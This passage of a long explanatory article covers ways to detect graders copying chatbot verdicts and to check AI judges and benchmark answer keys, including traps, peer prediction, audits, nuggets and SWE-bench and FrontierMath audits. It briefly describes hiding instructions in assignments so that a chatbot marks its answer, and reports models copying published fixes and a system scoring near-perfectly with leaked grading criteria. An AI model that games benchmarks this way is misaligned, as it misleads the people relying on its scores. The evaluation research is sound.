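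| New AI gets all of them right | 0% | 15% | 9% | below zero |
| Traps are harder for people too | 100% | 40% | 64% | 58% |

Traps become less useful as the AI improves. Once it gets them all right, graders who copy its answers do better on the traps than honest graders. The developer therefore has to keep testing the traps on the chatbots that graders are likely to use, running each trap several times because a model may get it wrong once and then get it right.

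Replacing old traps with ones that fool the newest models creates the second problem. Items that are hard for a good model also tend to be hard for people. If unassisted graders get 40 percent of the new traps wrong, a developer who still assumes a 15 percent error rate will calculate that 29 percent of answers were copied even when nobody copies. The developer has to measure the unassisted error rate by having people grade the same traps under supervision.

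Hidden instructions can serve as traps that don't depend on the AI's weaknesses. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes a system in which teachers hide an instruction in a homework assignment so that a chatbot's answer will contain a recognisable mark. A developer could similarly hide an instruction to give a particular wrong grade. But the system works only if students paste in the assignment unchanged. A student who retypes it never passes on the instruction, so a missing mark doesn't prove that the student did the work without a chatbot. A grader who photographs the screen would also avoid the trap.

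ICML's experience suggests that this method misses a lot of AI use. Among surveyed reviewers who were allowed limited AI use, 91.5 percent said they had used it, but the hidden phrases turned up in only about 2.9 percent of reviews under that policy. Much of the use was for polishing or understanding, which the phrases couldn't be expected to reveal. A wrong grade would also be weaker evidence of AI use than ICML's phrases, because honest graders give wrong grades too.

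### Scoring graders against each other

Peer prediction methods score people's answers when nobody knows the correct ones. They rely on the fact that people who examine the same item carefully tend to reach related conclusions.

Simply rewarding graders for agreeing with each other fails when they use the same chatbot. In the copying model described earlier, two honest graders agree on 74.5 percent of answers, while an honest grader and one who copies everything from the judge agree on 67.5 percent. But two graders who copy everything always agree. Once about 18 percent of graders copy everything, a copier agrees with her colleagues more often than an honest grader does.

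Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score that ignores whatever an AI's answers already predict. The developer has an AI grade the same items and sorts them by its grade. To score a grader, the developer takes an item that the AI passed, for example, and picks a colleague who also graded it. The grader gains a point if their grades match. The developer then takes a different item that the AI passed and the colleague graded. The grader loses a point if her grade on the first item matches the colleague's grade on the second. The developer does the same for items the AI failed and averages the results. For pass/fail grades, this gives

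score = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items with the same AI grade

A grader who copies this AI passes every item in the first group. She is as likely to match her colleague when they grade different items as when they grade the same one, so her expected score is 0. If half of the answers in the copying model deserve a pass, two honest graders match 74.5 percent of the time on the same item and 56.1 percent of the time on different items, which gives a score of 0.18. A grader who copies the AI for a random 40 percent of her grades would score about 0.11 against honest colleagues.

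Zhang and colleagues prove that honest work earns the best expected score under certain conditions. For the result to cover every possible way of cheating, the developer's AI must account for almost all of the correlation between the graders' AI answers and the truth, and among those AI answers themselves. A weaker condition is enough if the only alternatives to honest work on an item are copying and guessing without thinking. In that case, after allowing for the developer's AI, two honest graders' answers must still have more in common than two AI answers do, or than a person's answer and an AI answer do.

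Random copying fits the weaker condition, but it doesn't hold if a grader forms an opinion, looks at a chatbot's verdict and changes her mind only when she feels unsure. Zhang and colleagues regard strategies that blend a grader's own judgement with a chatbot's as complex and impractical, but this may be the most natural way to work for someone who has a chatbot open.

The researchers tested the conditions using labels from people and five language models on two datasets, one about offensive comments and one about which of two AI answers is better. The strict conditions generally failed because two sets of labels from one model remained correlated even after controlling for a third set. The weaker condition held in almost every case if the developer and the cheaters used the same model. It failed only for GPT-4 on the comparisons of AI answers, where two sets of its labels had more in common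 than two people's did (0.256 compared with 0.225 on the researchers' scale). GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models, and this task was the most like grading for a gold set, so the condition may fail more often with current models.

The researchers also replaced some of the real graders with simulated cheaters. Some took every label from GPT-4, and others guessed or mostly gave the most common label. The researchers judged each method by the probability that a real grader would score higher than a cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On the comparisons of AI answers, this probability averaged 0.85 for the new score, 0.70 for the same score without the AI adjustment, and 0.68 for the Dawid–Skene method. On the three kinds of labels for offensive comments, the adjustment added only 0.01 or 0.02.

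Partial copying would be harder to find than the copying in these simulations, where every AI cheater copied on every item. With 200 items, chance alone would move an honest grader's score by about 0.09 in either direction, which is more than the 0.07 difference between her score and that of a grader who copies on 40 percent of them.

The developer also has to guess which chatbot the graders use. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several models and keeping each grader's lowest result. They acknowledge that older methods may work better when cheaters are few or use many different models. Their method assumes that human judgement is the standard to aim for. If the AI is much more accurate than the graders, the agreement between graders that its answers don't explain may come from shared mistakes.

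### The audit sample

An audit sample shows more directly how people grade without AI. The developer randomly assigns some answers to supervised grading without AI and others to the usual process, then compares how often each set of grades agrees with the judge. The same pool of graders should do both kinds of work, because differences in skill between two groups would also affect how often they agree with the judge.

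In the copying model, unassisted graders agree with the judge on 67.5 percent of answers, and graders who copy 40 percent of its verdicts agree on 80.5 percent. The standard formula for the number of answers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two agreement rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With 0.805 and 0.675, n is about 175. Less copying needs a much larger audit:

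| What graders copy in the usual process | Agreement with judge | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of grades, from the judge | 87.0% | 70 |
| 40%, from the judge | 80.5% | 175 |
| 20%, from the judge | 74.0% | 765 |
| 10%, from the judge | 70.8% | about 3,200 |
| 40%, from a different leading model | 73.9% | 790 |

An audit of 175 answers per group can show that something is wrong, but it measures the copying rate only roughly. An estimate of 40 percent would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

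Having different people grade the same answers under both conditions removes differences in difficulty, so fewer answers are needed, about 130 in the model. But the formula treats every grade as independent, and one person's grades resemble each other. If each grader handles 25 answers and the correlation between one person's results is 0.05, the developer needs 2.2 times as many answers, or about 385 per group. It is therefore better to use more graders and give each one fewer answers.

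The supervision has to work, because if people in the audit room still copy 10 percent of their grades, the number of answers needed per group rises from 175 to about 300. ICML's experiment shows how serious this problem can be without supervision. Kim and colleagues found 940 papers that had a review from each of the randomly assigned groups, and the average scores differed by only 0.002 on a scale from 1 to 6 (95 percent confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

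This doesn't rule out an effect of AI use on scores. Judging by Pangram's figures, the policies may have changed actual AI use by as little as 13 percentage points. If so, the data would still fit a true effect of about half a point on the scores of each reviewer who used AI. Individual scores could also have moved closer to an AI's without changing the average, but the experiment couldn't detect this because it didn't compare reviewers' scores with an AI's.

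Supervision can also change how people grade. If supervised graders take more care and become 90 percent accurate instead of 85, their agreement with the judge rises to 70 percent, and the gap between their agreement and that of the usual process shrinks from 13 points to 10.5. If the usual process openly includes a good tool, part of the gap may come from the tool making grades more accurate.

At ten minutes per answer, 175 supervised grades take about 29 hours of work. At 50 minutes, the median for OpenAI's code reviewers, they take about 146 hours. The room and the supervisor cost extra. The developer can use the supervised grades both to test the graders and for the judge's final test. But the audit's result applies only to these graders and the tools they have now, so the developer would have to repeat the audit from time to time.

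### People who are used to grading with AI

An audit shows how people grade without AI now, but they may have become less skilled than they would be if they had never used it. A grader who has spent a year relying on a tool to find the returns policy may be slow to find it herself. If unassisted accuracy fell from 85 to 75 percent in the copying model, agreement with the judge would be 62.5 percent in the audit and 77.5 percent in the usual process. The developer would still correctly calculate a copying rate of 40 percent, but the audit grades would be a worse standard for testing the judge.

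A change in standards would be harder to notice. After reading thousands of AI verdicts, a grader might start to pass any answer that is polite and complete, even when grading without AI. The audit grades would then contain some of the judge's errors, and the gap between the two groups would shrink. The developer would overestimate how independent the graders were.

It isn't clear how large either effect is. Kim and colleagues cite studies from other kinds of work in which AI assistance reduced people's opportunities to develop expertise and critical thinking, and others in which it helped them learn. No study seems to have tested people who grade AI outputs before and after they got used to an assistant. Comparing today's heavy users with people who rarely use AI wouldn't settle the question, because the two groups probably differed to begin with.

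A developer could randomly assign new graders to work with or without an assistant for several months, then have everyone grade the same answers under supervision. A cheaper test would be to have experienced graders regrade answers they graded before they started using the assistant. But Shankar and colleagues observed that graders' criteria also drift without an assistant, so the developer would need to compare these graders with people who had never used it.

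## Checks that do not rest on a grader's overall verdict

A grader who has to mark a long answer "pass" or "fail" has good reason to ask a chatbot, and her verdict doesn't show whether she did. A developer can instead ask people for something more specific, such as a list of facts the answer should contain, or measure a result that nobody has to grade. AI can still influence these checks, because whoever writes the list or the test may use it.

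### People choose the information and AI finds it

Dietz proposes that experts decide which pieces of information matter and a language model only looks for them in each answer. Researchers who evaluate search engines call these pieces nuggets and have used them for over two decades. Matching them to answers by hand was expensive, but language models have made it cheap.

In Dietz's example, an expert reads reports about the avocado trade in random order, without knowing which system wrote each one. She highlights a sentence about criminal groups moving into the Mexican industry and adds the note "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity". A language model turns the sentence and the note into a question about how growing demand for avocados has contributed to crime in Mexico. She can edit the question, and she marks it as something a report must contain, should contain or should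 avoid. The model may not propose nuggets of its own.

She then asks the software which reports would match. It finds a passage in one report about violence linked to avocado production and scores it 4 out of 5. If her question is so specific that nothing matches, or so broad that everything does, she can reword it before saving it.

Suppose the finished list has four nuggets that a report must contain, four that it should contain and one that it should avoid, with weights of 2, 1 and −2. For simplicity, each match counts fully or not at all. A report with three of the "must" nuggets, two of the "should" nuggets and the unwanted claim covers five of the eight wanted nuggets, or 62.5 percent. Its weighted score is

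(3 × 2 + 2 × 1 − 2) / (4 × 2 + 4 × 1) = 6/12 = 50 percent

If anyone disputes the score, the developer can look up which nuggets the model found and in which sentences.

The expert decides what matters before seeing any AI's opinion of a report, but she does read AI-written reports, and she may not think of a fact that they all omit. In the coat example, if every draft gives a return period of 60 days, she may list 60 days as required information unless she looks up the policy. She may also reword her questions until one model matches them as she expects, and another model might match them differently. Dietz describes a prototype and reports no trial with users, so we don't know how much the tool helps.

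### When a system can guess the list

A list of nuggets works like an exam paper, so a system that knows the questions can score high without being much better. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 19 report requests from a 2024 TREC competition. For each request, assessors had read the relevant documents in Chinese, Russian or Persian and written, without AI help, about 10 to 20 questions with correct answers. A language model then checked each sentence of a report for those answers.

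The researchers built a report-writing system, Crucible, which generates its own nuggets and writes sentences to cover them. They gave it the assessors' nuggets to simulate a system that could guess them perfectly. The share of nuggets it covered rose by 44 to 59 percent. When Crucible also used the judge's prompts to filter its sentences, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

Dietz and colleagues don't believe these scores represent real progress. They compared two reports on one topic, one from the basic system and one from a version with inside knowledge, and couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts. A single pair is weak evidence, and knowing the whole list is an extreme case. But even without a leak, Crucible guessed some of the assessors' questions, including how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff.

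If a person drafts the list with AI, the list will probably be easier for other AI systems to guess. Dietz and colleagues warn of this even when people have filtered the AI's suggestions, and the University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends nuggets as a safeguard only on the assumption that AI didn't generate them. The experiment didn't compare AI-drafted lists with human ones, so it can't show how large the difference is.

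Using a model to draft the list of facts an answer should contain could inflate a chatbot's score. Suppose ten facts matter for a question about returns, and the model's draft includes seven of them. A chatbot built on the same model gives those seven in its answer. It would score 70 percent against a complete list but 100 percent against the draft. If the person who checks the draft adds one of the three missing facts, the chatbot still scores 7/8, or 88 percent. Deleting a bad item from a draft is fairly easy, but noticing a missing one takes much the same knowledge as writing the list unaided.

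It is therefore safer for the person to write a list before asking an AI for additions. If the software records which items came from the AI, the developer can calculate the score with and without them.

### Reference answers

For questions with one correct answer, people can write that answer and give it to the AI judge for comparison. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps in *No Free Labels*. Six models each answered 200 questions, including 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing test, MT-Bench, and 160 new ones on business and finance. Three analysts assessed whether each of the 1,200 answers was correct and could consult anything except chatbots. The researchers dropped the answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

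Five of the models then acted as judges. They worked with no reference answer, with an answer they had produced themselves, or with one that a person had written or corrected. These are GPT-4o's kappas with the analysts when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair:

| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
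| Questions GPT-4o had got wrong | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

On questions GPT-4o could answer, its own reference was nearly as useful as a person's. On questions it couldn't answer, its own reference didn't help, while a human one raised kappa to 0.80. A developer who looked only at the overall figure of 0.64 would miss how badly the judge did on those questions.

Good references also partly made up for a weaker judge. A small Qwen model with human references agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o with its own references did when grading single answers (0.63 compared with 0.52), but less when choosing between two answers (0.56 compared with 0.64).

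The gain from human references may be slightly exaggerated. The analysts could see the same references when they graded, so an error in a reference could have misled both them and the judge. The researchers checked the business and finance references at least twice, which should have kept such errors rare.

A reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't necessarily have to write it. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, references that it wrote and people confirmed gave a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human references, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. Checking AI-written references instead of writing them can therefore save a lot of work, but carelessly approving wrong ones can be worse than using no reference.

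GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's reference answers, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they examined were incorrect or inconsistent. In one answer, GPT-4 changed a −3 to a 3 halfway through calculating a triangle's area and concluded that the area was 0 instead of 3.

Human effort is therefore most valuable on questions the judge gets wrong, though a developer has to check some answers to find them. Current models can answer many more questions than GPT-4o, so they should need human references less often, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them. The leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested made many mistakes on one of their sets of response pairs, so good references probably still matter for difficult material.

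Questions without a short correct answer are harder to check against a reference answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports tests of three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. An AI's grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, so newer judges may do better, but one reference answer cannot cover every sound legal argument.

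### Outcomes that no grader decides

Programmers can test code by running it. Each task in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, comes from a real problem reported in a software project. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, one set of tests fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. A second set, which passes both before and after, checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The AI doesn't see the tests, and its fix has to pass all of them.

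Passing the tests shows that the code does what they check. It doesn't show that the code is secure, that another programmer could maintain it, or how the model found the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

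A computer can also check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent. People have to check proofs that are not in a formal language. In another test, First Proof, two or three referees reviewed the AI solutions to each of ten hard problems, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

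Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement, so a mistake in translating the problem can make a valid proof worthless. The researchers took statements for 50 of the 68 problems from an existing Google project and had AI translate the other 18, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The AI translations passed an initial review, but Epoch warns that its staff aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain. Lean also can't check whether a proof is interesting or whether a person could learn anything from it.

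Forecasts are easy to grade once the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

A developer needs many forecasts to compare two systems this way. Suppose some kind of event happens 70 percent of the time, and one system always predicts 70 percent while another always predicts 60. Their average scores would be 0.21 and 0.22. The developer would need about 660 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, and would have to wait for all of them to resolve. The score also doesn't measure the reasoning behind a forecast, and it can't be used for questions that no event will settle.

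The shop could compare two versions of the chatbot by randomly assigning each customer to one and counting how many in each group write again within a week. Detecting a drop in that share from 20 to 18 percent would take about 6,000 customers per version, according to the sample-size formula used for the audit sample. But a customer who wrongly hears that she has 60 days to return a coat may be satisfied that week and discover the mistake only when the shop refuses the coat on day 45.

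The checks compare as follows:

| Check | What it covers | Main cost | Where AI can still enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written nuggets | Facts that experts can list in advance | Expert time for every request | Matching nuggets, drafting the list |
| Reference answers | Questions with one correct answer | About an hour per question in *No Free Labels* | Comparing answers, drafting references |
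| Tests of code | Behaviour that the tests check | Writing and auditing the tests | Writing tests, remembering published fixes |
| Machine-checked proofs | Claims that someone can state formally | Translating the problem, computing time | Translating the problem |
| Resolved forecasts | Events with a clear outcome | Long waits and hundreds of questions | Deciding unclear outcomes |
| User behaviour | What people do after an answer | Thousands of users per version | Classifying what users write |

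None of these checks covers everything a person might notice in an answer. For example, an answer can contain every nugget on the list and still be so badly organised that the customer misses the one she needs.

### Errors in the answer keys

Removing the grader doesn't guarantee a correct standard. In 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Many of the 500 were still faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138, and another team checked every fault they reported.

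The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests were too strict. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

People found these faults, but o3's failures determined which problems they checked. This made the audit good at finding tests that reject correct fixes but poor at finding tests that accept wrong ones. A model can usually pass a test that is too lenient, so a problem with such a test was unlikely to be among the 138.

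OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. AI had a much larger role in this second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code. A researcher reviewed the agents' summaries and judged 200 tasks to be broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and identified 249 as broken.

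The engineers largely confirmed what the agents had found. "Not broken" was never their most common label for a task the agents had flagged, and their categories of fault overlapped with the agents' in 74 percent of cases. They also found faults the agents had missed. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, the main problem they chose most often was overly lenient tests, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review.

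This is encouraging evidence for AI-assisted repair, but the engineers' labels weren't fully independent of the AI. The engineers formed their own judgement first, but they could then read the AI's analysis before assigning a label, and OpenAI reports only the final labels. In Agudo's experiments, some people who had judged correctly abandoned their answer after seeing the AI's. A similar effect here would have made the agents look more accurate.

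The engineers also didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit can't show how many errors the filter missed. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes an outsider's audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24 percent of tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate of about 30 percent, partly because OpenAI also counted tests that were too lenient.

Mathematical answer keys have similar flaws. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult math problems, which models answer by submitting a short program. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right and promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

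By June, the share of problems found to have errors had risen to 42 percent. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 147 of the original 350. These totals don't show how many of the AI's flags people rejected, or whether people or AI found the additional errors. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements.

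Some of the errors had already come to light when models took the test. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that a run of GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest problems led Epoch to find faults in two for which the model should have received credit. A human reader found another error in one of the few public examples. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* includes a reply from the problem's author confirming that a formula in the problem made no sense.

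Outside readers can't check the problems that Epoch keeps private, but the Crucible experiment shows why a developer would want to keep a test secret. One compromise is to publish a few items and pay outside experts to check the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

### Repairing a gold set with AI

A developer could correct human grades the same way, by having people recheck every answer on which the judge and the graders disagree. In the statistical model described earlier, unassisted graders and the judge would disagree on about 65 of 200 answers. If experts rechecked all 65 without error, they would correct about 22 grades and raise the accuracy of the gold set from 85 to 96 percent.

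The repaired gold set would still contain seven or eight wrong grades, all on answers where the judge had made the same mistake. The judge's agreement with the gold set would rise from 67.5 to 78.75 percent, so the gold set would overstate the judge's true accuracy of 75 percent instead of understating it.

The developer can estimate this remaining error by having the experts recheck a random sample of the answers that the judge and graders agreed on. In the example, about one in 18 of the agreed grades would be wrong. A second AI could help find some of these errors, but only where its mistakes differ from the judge's.

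Repair may also work less well for grades than for code and maths. An engineer can run a test that an AI has flagged, and a mathematician can redo a calculation. But if an AI flags a grade because an answer seems unhelpful, the expert has little to check the flag against except her own opinion. She should regrade the answer before she sees the flag. The developer should also mix in answers that the AI didn't flag, so that she can't guess which ones it doubted.
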